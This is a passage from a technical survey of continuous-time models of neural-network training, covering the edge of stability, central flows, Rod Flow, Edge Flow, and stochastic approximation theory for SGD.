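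The Jacobian test shows whether the leftover term is itself the gradient of a function. Let M be the rate at which the Hessian H changes as θ moves along ∇L. The Jacobian of H²∇L is a sum of symmetric terms and the product HM, and a product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. F₂ is therefore a gradient only if HM = MH everywhere. This holds in one dimension and on quadratic losses, where M = 0, but not for losses in general. In the two-layer example, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian of F₂ differ by r(u⁴ − v⁴)/3, which is zero only where the layers are balanced or the network already fits the data.

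Barrett and Dherin give formulas for higher corrections in their appendix, assuming that all of them are gradients. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, state that the second correction for heavy-ball momentum is in general not a gradient. In their formula, the ratio of the H²∇L coefficient to the T coefficient depends on μ, and it must be 2 for the correction to be a gradient. The ratio is 4 for plain GD but 2.002 for momentum with μ = 0.9, where the second correction is therefore almost a gradient. Lyu and colleagues had already noticed that this correction approaches a gradient as μ approaches 1.

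GD takes gradient steps on L by definition, but the corrected flow loses its potential in the translation to continuous time. This loss does not make GD behave worse. Similarly, Cattaneo and Shigida prove that, with a small enough step, the iterates of full-batch momentum approach a surface on which the method is exactly plain GD on a modified loss. The flow that interpolates those iterates still has no potential beyond the first correction, but it can have a Lyapunov function. For small η, the term −‖∇L‖² dominates the rate of change of L along the corrected flow, so L keeps decreasing.

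If F is not conservative, even the first correction generally has no potential. For the planar field (−ax − by, bx − ay), the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian of −½JF are −ab and ab, which are equal only if a or b is zero. The correction is still useful. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, the uncorrected flow spirals into the origin, but the discrete steps spiral outwards once η exceeds 0.198. The flow with one correction also spirals outwards once η exceeds 0.202. A similar outward push arises in two-player training.

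### Why the series breaks down

Over one step, a flow dθ/dt = −cθ multiplies θ by exp(−cη). To match GD's factor of 1 − ηλ on a quadratic loss, c must equal −log(1 − ηλ)/η, which expands to

c = λ(1 + ηλ/2 + (ηλ)²/3 + (ηλ)³/4 + …)

The corrections are small only when ηλ is small. At ηλ = 0.1, the first two are 0.05 and 0.0033. At ηλ = 1.5, the first two are both 0.75, the third is 0.84, and later terms keep growing. At ηλ = 1, GD reaches the minimum in one step, which no finite rate of decay can do, so the series must fail at or before that value. Above 1, GD jumps over the minimum. A real-valued flow in one dimension cannot cross it, because its velocity there is zero.

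| Factor per step | ηλ = 0.1 | ηλ = 0.5 | ηλ = 1.5 | ηλ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.9000 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −1.500 |
| Gradient flow | 0.9048 | 0.607 | 0.223 | 0.082 |
| With the first correction | 0.9003 | 0.535 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| With the first two corrections | 0.9000 | 0.513 | 0.024 | 0.00002 |

In the last column, GD diverges, but each added correction makes the flow converge faster. On losses that are not quadratic, the full series usually diverges even for small steps, so it is useful only when cut off after a few terms.

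Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01 and compared GD with gradient flow, with and without the first correction. While training was stable, plain gradient flow approximated GD well, and the corrected flow stayed visibly closer to GD in its parameters, loss and outputs. Once the sharpness reached 2/η and GD began to oscillate, both flows moved far from GD. Most of the gap between GD and gradient flow arose in this later phase. They judged the first correction too small to be worth including in their own model of training.

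### The principal flow

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, replace the divergent series with the function it came from. They keep the terms of every order that contain only the gradient and the Hessian, and drop those with third or higher derivatives. The remaining terms add up to a logarithm. In their principal flow, the velocity along each Hessian eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, is the gradient's component in that direction multiplied by

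log(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ)

When ηλ is small, this factor is close to −1 and the flow is close to gradient flow. On a quadratic loss, the principal flow passes exactly through every gradient descent iterate for any step size.

When ηλ is above 1, the logarithm's argument is negative, so its value is complex: log(ηλ − 1) + iπ. The imaginary part lets the path go around the minimum instead of through it. At ηλ = 1.5, a path starting at 1 passes through about 0.71i halfway through the first step and ends the step at −0.5, exactly where GD lands. The real part is negative when ηλ is between 1 and 2, so the oscillation dies out, and positive when ηλ is above 2, so the oscillation grows. Cattaneo and Shigida derive a similar flow for momentum.

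On other losses the principal flow is only approximate, and in general it is not the gradient of a real-valued function. Rosca and colleagues tested it on a five-layer network small enough for them to compute every Hessian eigenvalue. At the edge of stability, it predicted the next GD iterate better than either gradient flow or gradient flow with the first correction. It also predicted the steps on which the loss rose, while the other two flows predicted a fall on those steps.

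For VGG, a much larger image classifier, they predicted only the gradient's component along the sharpest direction after the next step. The principal flow again did much better than the other two. But to make the calculation feasible, they held the eigenvalue and eigenvector fixed during the step, which reduces the prediction to multiplying the component by 1 − ηλ. This is the same as GD on a quadratic, so the test supports a local quadratic approximation of the loss more than it supports the flow.

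Over many steps, the principal flow loses its advantage. GD's parameters are always real, but on a loss that is not quadratic, the flow's parameters need not return to real values at the end of each step. In a small regression network with sharpness above 2/η, the imaginary part of the flow's parameters built up and the error grew with it. Cohen and colleagues likewise report that the principal flow cannot follow GD's long-term path once training oscillates.

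## Large steps: the edge of stability and central flows

None of the flows so far can follow an oscillating run for long, so Cohen and colleagues model the local average of the iterates instead of the iterates themselves. Their central flow is a differential equation for this average, which moves smoothly even while GD jumps back and forth across it.

### The threshold 2/η

On the one-parameter loss λθ²/2, each GD step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The iterates shrink towards zero if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. At λ = 2/η the factor is −1, and GD alternates between θ and −θ. Above 2/η, θ still changes sign at every step, but its magnitude grows. With η = 0.01 and λ = 210, for example, the factor is −1.1, so an oscillation grows about 14,000-fold in a hundred steps.

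A quadratic loss in many parameters splits into separate one-parameter problems, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian H. GD is stable only if the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness S, is at most 2/η. A quadratic approximates a network's loss near any point, so GD should become unstable wherever S exceeds 2/η. Classical convergence proofs assume that training never enters such a region.

### A measured run

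Real training does enter it. In the vision transformer run described earlier, the sharpness climbs to its threshold of 200 in about 2,900 steps. This climb, called progressive sharpening, is common in neural networks but has no theoretical explanation yet. Once the sharpness passes 200, GD begins to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The oscillation grows, as the quadratic approximation predicts, and soon raises the loss.

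The sharpness then drops quickly below 200, the oscillation dies down, and the sharpness starts to climb again. On a quadratic, the run would have diverged. Similar cycles recur for the rest of training. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reaches 200, and GD then oscillates in two directions. The loss goes up and down over short stretches but falls over long ones.

Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. According to Cohen and colleagues, it looks much the same in small experiments and in larger ones, such as training on ImageNet. These findings concern full-batch training, because minibatch noise changes the threshold.

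### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

The drop in sharpness comes from a term that the quadratic approximation leaves out. Suppose GD is displaced by a distance x from a central point θ̄, along the top eigenvector u (a vector of length 1). Expanding the gradient around θ̄ gives

∇L(θ̄ + xu) = ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S + terms of order x³

The term xSu drives the oscillation because it contributes −ηxSu to each GD step, which carries the parameters from one side of θ̄ to the other when ηS is close to 2.

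The term (x²/2)∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which contribute x²/2 times the gradient of uᵀHu with u held fixed. This gradient equals ∇S because uᵀHu equals S at the top eigenvector u, and u maximises uᵀHu among unit vectors, so a small rotation of u does not change it to first order. Since GD subtracts the gradient, each step also moves the parameters by −(ηx²/2)∇S, in the direction that lowers the sharpness. The oscillation changes sign at every step and cancels over time, but these small moves add up because x² is always positive.

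Cohen and colleagues credit this mechanism, called self-stabilization, to Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023). Its effect grows with x², so it is negligible while the oscillation is small but strengthens rapidly as the oscillation grows, which is why the sharpness drops suddenly.

A loss with two parameters shows the whole cycle. It simplifies an example that Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, analyses:

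L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

where ε is a small positive number. A GD step replaces x with (1 − ηy)x and y with y + η(ε − x²/2). On the line x = 0 the sharpness is y.

With η = 0.3, the threshold is 6.67. With ε = 0.01, y rises by 0.003 per step while x is tiny. Once y passes 6.67, x flips sign and |x| grows at every step, but y keeps rising until |x| exceeds √(2ε), which is 0.141. When |x| reaches 0.3, y is falling by about 0.01 per step. Once y drops below 6.67, |x| starts to shrink, and when |x| is below 0.141 again, y rises again.

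### The central flow for one unstable direction

To derive the central flow, let θ̄ be the local time average of the iterates, so that x averages to zero. Averaging the expansion above removes the term xSu and replaces x² with its average, σ². The average of the iterates then moves according to

dθ̄/dt = −∇L − (σ²/2)∇S

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, whose strength σ² is still unknown. Cohen and colleagues determine it from the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes along the flow at the rate

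dS/dt = −∇S · ∇L − (σ²/2)‖∇S‖²

The first term is the change that gradient flow alone would produce, and it is positive during progressive sharpening. The sharpness stays at 2/η only if the two terms cancel, which requires

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖²

In the two-parameter example, ∇S is (0, 1) and ∇L is (0, −ε) on the line x = 0, so σ² = 2ε. At this size of oscillation, y neither rises nor falls. If gradient flow alone would lower the sharpness, the formula gives a negative number, so σ² is set to zero and the central flow follows gradient flow away from the threshold.

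Substituting σ² into the flow gives

dθ̄/dt = −[∇L − ((∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The bracket is the gradient with its component along ∇S removed, so the central flow is a projected gradient flow. It stays on the surface S = 2/η and follows the component of −∇L tangent to that surface. GD pushes the sharpness down in bursts, which the central flow replaces with a continuous push of the same average strength.

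With time measured as t = kη, the step size affects the path only by setting where the surface lies. A larger η confines training to a smaller, flatter region, but each step covers more time. Cohen and colleagues find that in full-batch training the gain in speed usually outweighs the confinement, so larger steps lower the loss faster as long as they do not cause divergence.

### The loss along the central flow

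The loss at θ̄ changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² + (∇S · ∇L)²/‖∇S‖²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most ‖∇L‖², so the loss never rises along the central flow and is a Lyapunov function for it. The loss falls more slowly than under gradient flow, where its rate of change is −‖∇L‖², because the projection removes the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. On the surface S = 2/η, the central flow is also the gradient flow of the loss restricted to that surface.

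This guarantee covers the loss at θ̄, not at the iterates, which sit on the walls of the valley as GD oscillates across it. To second order, the oscillation adds ½Sσ² to the average loss, which equals σ²/η because S = 2/η. Even a smoothed training curve can therefore rise for a while if σ² grows quickly. Practitioners sometimes compute the loss at a running average of the weights, which should be close to the loss along the central flow.

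The gradient is similarly misleading at the edge of stability. Its norm is much larger at the iterates than at θ̄, because most of the gradient there points across the valley and cancels from one step to the next.

### Several unstable directions

When several eigenvalues have reached 2/η, a single number no longer describes the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues replace σ² with a covariance matrix C, which records the size of the oscillation in each direction and how the directions vary together. The flow becomes

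dθ̄/dt = −∇L − ½∇⟨H, C⟩

where ⟨H, C⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and the gradient treats C as constant. Three conditions determine C:

- No eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η.
- C may contain oscillations only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals 2/η.
- C must be a valid covariance matrix, with no negative variances.

Finding C means solving a small optimization problem, called a semidefinite complementarity problem, at every moment. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, compare it to a ball on a floor. The floor pushes up only when the ball touches it, and only hard enough to stop the ball from sinking. Similarly, the oscillation pushes only on eigenvalues at the threshold. The result is again a projected gradient flow, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along it, however many eigenvalues are at the threshold.

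In the vision transformer run, C was zero until about step 2,900, described one direction until about step 3,600, and then two. Later, while three eigenvalues were unstable, the oscillations looked erratic, but the flow accurately predicted their variance in each direction.

### RMSProp

RMSProp is Adam without momentum, so it keeps only a running average of each gradient component's square. Cohen and colleagues first study a simpler version that keeps one running average, q, of the whole gradient's squared length. Its effective step size is η/√q, so the stability condition becomes ηS/√q ≤ 2.

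Oscillations now restore stability in two ways. They lower S, as in GD, and they also lengthen the gradient, which raises q and shrinks the steps. Training settles where ηS/√q is 2, or equivalently where the effective step size is

η/√q = 2/S

This is the largest stable step at the current parameters, and the optimizer finds it without computing the sharpness. The setting η no longer appears in the formula and affects the central flow only through σ², the strength of the sharpness penalty, which increases with η.

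A larger η can therefore slow training at first, because the penalty diverts some of the movement from lowering the loss. Later it speeds training up, because the parameters have reached flatter regions where 2/S is larger. To test this explanation, Cohen and colleagues ran a flow that took steps of 2/S but had no sharpness penalty. Over the long term it trained more slowly than the central flow, because it went through sharper regions and took smaller steps.

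The descent guarantee for GD does not carry over to the simplified RMSProp, where the loss at the centre changes at a rate proportional to −‖∇L‖² − (σ²/2)∇S · ∇L. During progressive sharpening ∇S · ∇L is negative, so a strong enough penalty makes the loss rise. The flow is a projection in the joint space of θ and q, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it is not a gradient flow and that no function that decreases along it is immediately apparent.

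Full RMSProp keeps a separate average qᵢ for each parameter. With time counted in steps and ν again the fraction that the average retains at each step, its central flow is

dθᵢ/dt = −(η/√qᵢ) [∇L + ½∇⟨H, C⟩]ᵢ

dqᵢ/dt = ((1 − ν)/ν) [(∇L)ᵢ² + (4qᵢ/η²)Cᵢᵢ − qᵢ]

The term with Cᵢᵢ is the oscillation's contribution to the squared gradient. In experiments, the averages usually settled at values that depended only on the current parameters. The resulting step sizes sᵢ = η/√qᵢ are the ones that minimise

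Σᵢ 1/sᵢ + (1/η²) Σᵢ sᵢ(∇L)ᵢ²

among all step sizes that keep training stable. The first sum favours large steps. The second is proportional to the speed at which the loss would fall, so minimising it slows training down, but it matters less as η grows. This explains how RMSProp adapts to the curvature of the loss even though it only ever uses gradients.

### How closely the central flow tracks training

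Cohen and colleagues ran GD and both forms of RMSProp alongside their central flows and simpler flows that ignore the oscillation. They trained six architectures, each with squared-error loss and with cross-entropy loss. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer classified images from part of CIFAR-10, while an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences.

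In the vision transformer run, GD stays close to the central flow in parameter space even after it has moved away from gradient flow. Gradient flow is briefly closer to GD just after the sharpness reaches 200, because the central flow starts lowering the sharpness at once, while GD does so only after its oscillation has grown. The other architectures generally gave the same result. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and usually matched the network's outputs, while gradient flow led to different outputs. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, while GD's sharpness fluctuates around that level and gradient flow's keeps rising.

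This is strong evidence for small networks trained on full batches. Computing the central flow requires repeated estimates of the top eigenvectors and of third derivatives, which takes too much compute for large networks. Cohen and colleagues expect the results to hold at larger scales because the edge of stability itself looks similar there, but they could not test this. They have no central flow for momentum or for minibatch training.

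Even on small networks, the approximation gets worse in several situations:

- **Larger steps.** The error builds up faster as η increases. With very large steps GD sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does.
- **Cross-entropy loss.** Terms beyond third order and large spikes in the gradient both cause errors, and both are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.
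- **Rectified linear units.** When the researchers gradually changed a smooth activation function into a rectified linear unit, the flow became steadily less accurate. Max pooling, which also has kinks, often causes the same problem.

RMSProp's central flow is somewhat less accurate than GD's, at least when measured by distance in parameter space.

### A limit that produces the central flow

The derivation above leaves "local average" vague. The usual way to make such an argument precise is to take η to zero with the loss fixed, but then 2/η goes to infinity and training never reaches the threshold.

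Berthier instead keeps η fixed and writes the loss as g + εh, where ε is small. The function g describes a steep valley whose floor consists of equally good minima, and h gives the floor a slope. In the two-parameter example, g is ½yx² and h is −y. GD then has three timescales. It crosses the valley at every step, completes a self-stabilization cycle in a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and moves along the floor over a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

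As ε goes to zero, GD's path approaches the central flow, which is the gradient flow of h along the valley floor, confined to the part where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The derivation also shows that, with one unstable direction, σ² is the squared oscillation averaged over a full self-stabilization cycle.

The next term in the expansion describes the cycle itself. In the two-parameter example, write |x| = √ε a and y = 2/η + √ε b, and measure time as s = √ε k. Then

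da/ds = ηab

db/ds = η(1 − a²/2)

These equations conserve b²/2 + a²/4 − ½ log a², so a and b follow closed loops. Near the balance point a = √2, b = 0, one loop takes about 2π/(η√(2ε)) steps, or 148 steps when η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises this to 1,481 steps and makes the swings in sharpness one tenth as large for the same loop in a and b.

Over many cycles, smaller terms make the loops grow or shrink. Berthier adds ½ζx³ to the valley function and finds that the loops shrink if ζ² is above 2/9 and grow if it is below. In neural networks with one unstable eigenvalue, the loops always seem to shrink, but the reason is unknown.

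When a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold 2/η, the fluctuations become larger and persist. At any moment the oscillation lies along a single line, but holding both eigenvalues at the threshold generally requires an average push in two directions, so the oscillation has to keep changing direction.

The derivation is formal. It matches terms of equal size in ε without bounding the remainder, and it assumes that the limiting path never crosses the threshold. This assumption can fail in the two-parameter example, where the factor 1 − ηy passes through zero on the way to the threshold and leaves x extremely small. The sharpness can then rise far above 2/η before the oscillation is large enough to push it down.

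Berthier's test loss includes a small sideways slope, −εx, that prevents this. In a run without the slope, the sharpness went well past the threshold, and the eventual correction was so violent that GD diverged. He conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance across the valley, which could come from noise or rounding errors.

### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

The central flow averages over the self-stabilization cycle, so it cannot show the sharpness overshooting 2/η and falling back. Two models from 2026 average only over consecutive steps and describe the oscillation with a separate differential equation.

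Regis and Chewi picture two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod, with midpoint m and half-length vector δ. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients at the two ends, m + δ and m − δ. One GD step changes m by exactly −(η/2)(g₊ + g₋), and changes the matrix δδᵀ by exactly

(η²/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − 2δδᵀ

They track δδᵀ because δ reverses direction at almost every step at the edge of stability, so no smooth curve can follow it, but the reversal does not affect δδᵀ. Rod Flow turns both rules into differential equations and adds the first finite-step correction to the equation for m.

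On a quadratic, the rod shrinks when S is below 2/η and grows when S is above it, so Rod Flow has the correct threshold. On the loss Sθ²/2 − Qθ⁴/4, with Q positive and S just above 2/η, the rod settles at a squared half-length of (S − 2/η)/Q. This is exactly the value of θ² at which a GD step takes θ to −θ.

Regis and Chewi tested Rod Flow on three networks, each trained on 1,000 examples with squared-error loss. They ran GD for 20,000 to 27,000 steps, until the oscillations became regular, then compared the flows with GD over the next 4,000 steps. Rod Flow and the central flow were orders of magnitude closer to GD than gradient flow was. Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network with 5,938 parameters, but somewhat less accurate on a fully connected network with 156,710 parameters and a transformer with 492,273.

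Rod Flow's clearer advantage is speed. In a timing test, one step took 17 to 19 milliseconds regardless of the number of unstable eigenvalues. A step of the central flow took 122 milliseconds with no unstable eigenvalues and 296 milliseconds with four.

Rod Flow can fail without the long warm-up. When Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, started it from the beginning of training on a small fully connected network, the sharpness kept rising past 2/η, as it does under gradient flow. Before the oscillation has grown, the gradients at the two ends of the rod consist mostly of the gradient at the midpoint, so the rod's length depends on that gradient and does not start to grow exponentially when the sharpness crosses the threshold. Berthier saw the same failure on his two-parameter loss.

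Edge Flow, Marion's own model, builds the exponential growth in. Its centre moves with the average of the gradients at θ̄ + xu and θ̄ − xu, and its direction u turns towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The size of the oscillation follows

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

This equation comes from the quadratic case, where a GD step multiplies the size of the oscillation by ηS − 1, which equals 1 + η(S − 2/η). Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then swings around it with decreasing amplitude, as it does under GD.

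The equation also shows why the oscillation needs a disturbance to start. With η = 0.01 and the sharpness at half its threshold, x shrinks by a factor of e at every step, so after a few hundred steps almost nothing would be left to grow. Marion therefore stops x from falling below a small minimum.

Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot and the swings in six runs, which covered a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, each trained with both losses on 1,000 images. The networks had between 293,000 and 661,000 parameters. Marion ran the central flow in only one of the six, the convolutional network with squared-error loss. In that run, the two flows stayed closer to each other in parameter space than either did to GD, so Edge Flow's better account of the sharpness did little to improve the predicted path. Berthier similarly judges the newer models in general to be only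 slightly more accurate than the central flow, because the cycles they predict often have the wrong size or timing.

Solving Edge Flow more accurately does not make it a better model of GD. When Marion divided each GD step into eight smaller steps of the flow, the flow no longer reproduced GD's spike in the loss at the start of the edge of stability. The timing of the swings matched GD best with a single coarse step per GD step.

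The difference is greatest when η is very large. On a small fully connected network with η = 0.4, GD diverged within a few steps, while Edge Flow with four smaller steps per GD step trained stably and diverged only at around η = 0.5. This could help in designing a more stable optimizer, although each smaller step takes about three times as much compute as a GD step. But it makes Edge Flow wrong as a prediction of GD, in the same way as the central flow, which also keeps converging in runs where GD diverges.

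## Decaying steps: why noise averages out to an ODE

The central flow and its successors describe full-batch training. With minibatches, every step also carries sampling noise, and an ODE can describe the run only if that noise averages out. The oldest way to achieve this is to shrink the step size during the run, so that more and more samples go into each unit of flow time. Give step k its own step size ηₖ and write the rule as

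θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηₖ(F(θₖ) + ξₖ₊₁)

where F is the update field and ξₖ₊₁ is noise whose mean is zero, whatever happened earlier in the run. Statisticians call a rule of this form stochastic approximation, and the argument that connects it to dθ/dt = F(θ) is the ODE method.

### The Robbins–Monro conditions

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the input at which a noisy response has a chosen average. Their method applies, for example, to finding the dose at which a fraction p of subjects responds, when each test shows only whether one subject responded to one dose. The rule raises the dose by ηₖp after a failure to respond and lowers it by ηₖ(1 − p) after a response. The average move is zero only at the right dose. Their proof needs two conditions on the step sizes, the first of which they wrote in an equivalent form:

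Σ ηₖ = ∞ and Σ ηₖ² < ∞

The first condition lets the run travel far enough. Step k advances the flow by a time ηₖ, so if the step sizes have a finite sum, the run covers only a finite time along the flow. On the loss θ²/2 without noise, step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on multiply θ by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of these factors tends to 1/2, so a run that starts at θ = 1 converges to 1/2 instead of the minimum at 0.

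The second condition controls the noise. Step k adds noise ηₖξₖ₊₁ to the parameters. Noise terms from different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If each ξₖ₊₁ has variance at most σ², the total noise from step n onwards has variance at most σ² times the sum of ηₖ² over those steps. When the squared step sizes have a finite sum, this bound goes to zero as n grows.

The step size 1/k meets both conditions, because the sum of 1/k grows without limit (like log k) while the sum of 1/k² is π²/6. On the loss θ²/2, this step size makes θₖ₊₁ the average of the first k noise terms. Convergence in this special case is the law of large numbers, as *Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) also points out. After 1,000 steps the standard deviation of θ is 0.03σ.

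A constant step size meets the first condition but not the second. On the same loss, the variance of θ settles at ησ²/(2 − η), so with η = 0.1 the standard deviation stays at 0.23σ however long training runs.

### Why the iterates shadow the flow

Robbins and Monro treated a single parameter, where every continuous field is a gradient, and assumed that the average move always points towards the solution. Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, dropped both restrictions by comparing the iterates with the solutions of an ODE. He matched iterate k to the solution at flow time η₀ + … + ηₖ₋₁.

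Start the flow at the run's current position θₙ and follow both for a fixed flow time T. The run leaves the flow for two reasons, the Euler error from finite steps and the noise accumulated along the way. The flow can then amplify the gap. If F changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, then

gap ≤ (accumulated noise + Euler error) × exp(ℓT)

A similar exponential made the bounds for full-batch GD useless over long times. Here T is fixed, so the exponential is a constant, and both errors in the bracket go to zero as n grows.

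With ηₖ = 1/k, one unit of flow time that starts at step n ends near step 2.72n and accumulates noise with a variance of about 0.63σ²/n. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.08σ for a unit starting at step 100 and 0.008σ for one starting at step 10,000. With a constant step of 0.01, every unit of flow time takes 100 steps and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1σ, no matter when it starts.

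The condition on the squares is stronger than the argument needs, because the noise has to vanish only over each fixed stretch, not over the whole remaining run. Benaïm (1996) shows in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations* that if the updates have bounded fourth moments, it is enough for the cubes of the step sizes to have a finite sum. This allows step sizes of 1/√k, whose squares have an infinite sum. Under one of Ljung's sets of assumptions, which includes bounded random inputs, any step size proportional to k^(−a) with 0 < a ≤ 1 works.

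Even if the iterates shadow a solution of the ODE over every stretch of fixed length, the whole run may not follow a single solution. Each restart puts the flow on a slightly different solution, and near a saddle point two neighbouring solutions can end up far apart.

### Where the iterates can end up

The limit set of a run is the set of points that the run keeps coming arbitrarily close to. Early results, including those of Kushner and Clark in 1978, concerned stable equilibria. A run converges to a stable equilibrium if it infinitely often enters a fixed bounded region well inside that equilibrium's basin. Benaïm asked what remains true when nothing is known about the flow's behaviour. He was motivated by a group of neural network learning rules whose update field, unlike that of backpropagation, was not a gradient.

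If the iterates stay bounded, then with probability one their limit set is invariant and internally chain transitive. Borkar (2026), in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited*, gives this theorem in the form due to Benaïm (1999), in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*.

A set is invariant if a solution of the ODE that starts in the set stays there for all future and past time. It is chain transitive if one can get from any point of the set to any other by alternately following the flow and making a small jump, no matter how small the jumps and how long the stretches between them are required to be. "Internally" means that the whole path stays inside the set. The jumps represent the errors that remain after each restart.

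An isolated minimum qualifies as a one-point set because the flow stays there. The region around it does not qualify, because the flow from a point with higher loss lowers the loss by a definite amount, and sufficiently small jumps cannot bring it back to its starting value. For a gradient field with isolated critical points, only single critical points qualify, so every bounded run converges to one of them. Ljung adds that if the noise acts in every direction, the run cannot converge to a saddle point with a direction of negative curvature.

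When the critical points are not isolated, as in many large networks, Benaïm's results still show that the limit set consists of critical points, provided the loss takes only finitely many values at them. But the run may drift forever along a connected set of these points.

A cycle qualifies as a set, although no single point on it does. Take a field on the plane that turns points about the origin at one radian per unit of flow time and pulls them towards the unit circle. The flow carries any point on the circle to any other without a jump. Because no point on the circle stays still, a run that approaches the circle has to keep going round. With ηₖ = 1/k, each turn takes 2π units of flow time, which multiplies the step count by about 535. A turn that starts at step 1,000 ends near step 535,000, and the next one ends near step 287 million, so the run would look on a plot as if it had converged.

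The limit set can even contain motion that no solution of the ODE shows. In an example of Benaïm's, every solution moves round a circle in one direction and comes to rest at one of two equilibria. But a tiny jump can carry a point past an equilibrium, so the whole circle is internally chain transitive. Benaïm also proves that the theorem is the best possible under its assumptions, since for every set of the permitted kind, some vanishing disturbance makes a run approach exactly that set. If the step sizes fall fast enough for the given field, this extra behaviour disappears and the run approaches a single solution of the ODE.

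The theorem therefore justifies the ODE for any sufficiently regular field F, whether or not F has a potential. Convergence to a point needs further conditions on F, such as the absence of cycles.

### The assumptions in practice

Boundedness is an assumption about the run, and it can be false. The loss log(1 + e⁻ᶿ), a one-parameter version of cross-entropy on a correctly classified example, keeps falling as θ grows, so its flow goes to infinity. Benaïm's paper gives one sufficient condition for boundedness, which is that some function grows with distance from the origin and falls by a fixed amount along the flow whenever θ is far out. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) describes an alternative to the ODE method that uses a suitable Lyapunov function to prove boundedness and convergence together. Karmakar (2020) writes in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov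 Noise* that verifiable conditions for boundedness are very hard to find when the data are correlated and depend on the parameters.

The standard theorem also requires the field to change at a limited rate, but the gradient jumps at kinks in the loss. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) extends the theorem to set-valued fields, such as those Bolte and Pauwels use for networks with rectified linear units.

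The draws in SGD can remain independent even when training data is reused. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compare two versions of SGD for linear regression. One version draws a fresh example from the population at each step, so F is minus the gradient of the population loss. The other draws at random from n stored examples, which keeps the draws independent but makes F minus the gradient of the training loss. The two runs separate after on the order of n steps. The usual shuffled passes through the data do make the draws within an epoch dependent.

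The step size does not always need to decay to zero. If one setting of the parameters fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes there, and Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien prove that the continuous model of SGD then converges without any decay. When no perfect fit exists, some noise persists at the minimum, and a constant step size keeps the parameters moving around it.

### Correlated data

Averaging also works for the correlated data streams of reinforcement learning, because shrinking the step size η slows the parameters but not the data. One unit of flow time contains about 1/η observations, so when η is small, the data can cover their long-run distribution while θ barely moves.

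Correlation makes the averaging less efficient. If noise terms j steps apart have correlation 0.9ʲ, a long sum of them has 19 times the variance of a sum of independent terms. *Berry–Esseen bounds for stochastic approximation with Markovian noise* (2026) makes the general point that error analysis for correlated data must include dependence over time as well as the noise in single steps. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) treats correlated noise with frequent extreme values.

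Borkar's version of the theorem also allows the distribution of the data to depend on θ, as it does when a policy's actions affect what it observes next. He warns that the average gradient is then generally not the gradient of the average loss. Suppose the loss on an observation z is ½‖θ − z‖², and z has mean (−by, bx) when the parameters are θ = (x, y). For each fixed z, the update z − θ is minus the gradient of that loss. The average update is (−x − by, bx − y), which is the planar field from before with a = 1 and has no potential unless b = 0. Borkar notes that finite-difference methods avoid this problem because they approximate the gradient of the average loss. Backpropagation on sampled data still has the problem because it computes the individual gradients.

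Borkar also goes beyond Markov data, where the next observation depends only on the current one (and on θ). A stationary stream with longer memory acts on the iterates like a Markov stream with the same joint distribution of neighbouring observations, apart from an error that vanishes. If the stream can settle into one of several separate long-run patterns, the run follows the field for the pattern its stream settles into. Borkar proposes this as a way to think about attention in transformers and continual learning, but does not test it on a trained model.

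### Finite runs with a nearly constant step

The Robbins–Monro conditions depend only on the infinite tail of the step sizes, so a finite training run neither satisfies nor violates them. Any finite list of step sizes, for example, can be continued with 1/k to satisfy them. For a finite run, the size of the errors matters, and the limit theorem does not bound it.

Fontaine, De Bortoli and Durmus (2020), in *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart*, show that for smooth losses, the root-mean-square distance between SGD with constant step size η and gradient flow over a fixed flow time is of order √η, compared with order η for full-batch GD. Reducing the SGD distance to order η requires a batch size that grows in proportion to 1/η. The constants depend on the length of the run, and the distance does not go to zero as the run gets longer.

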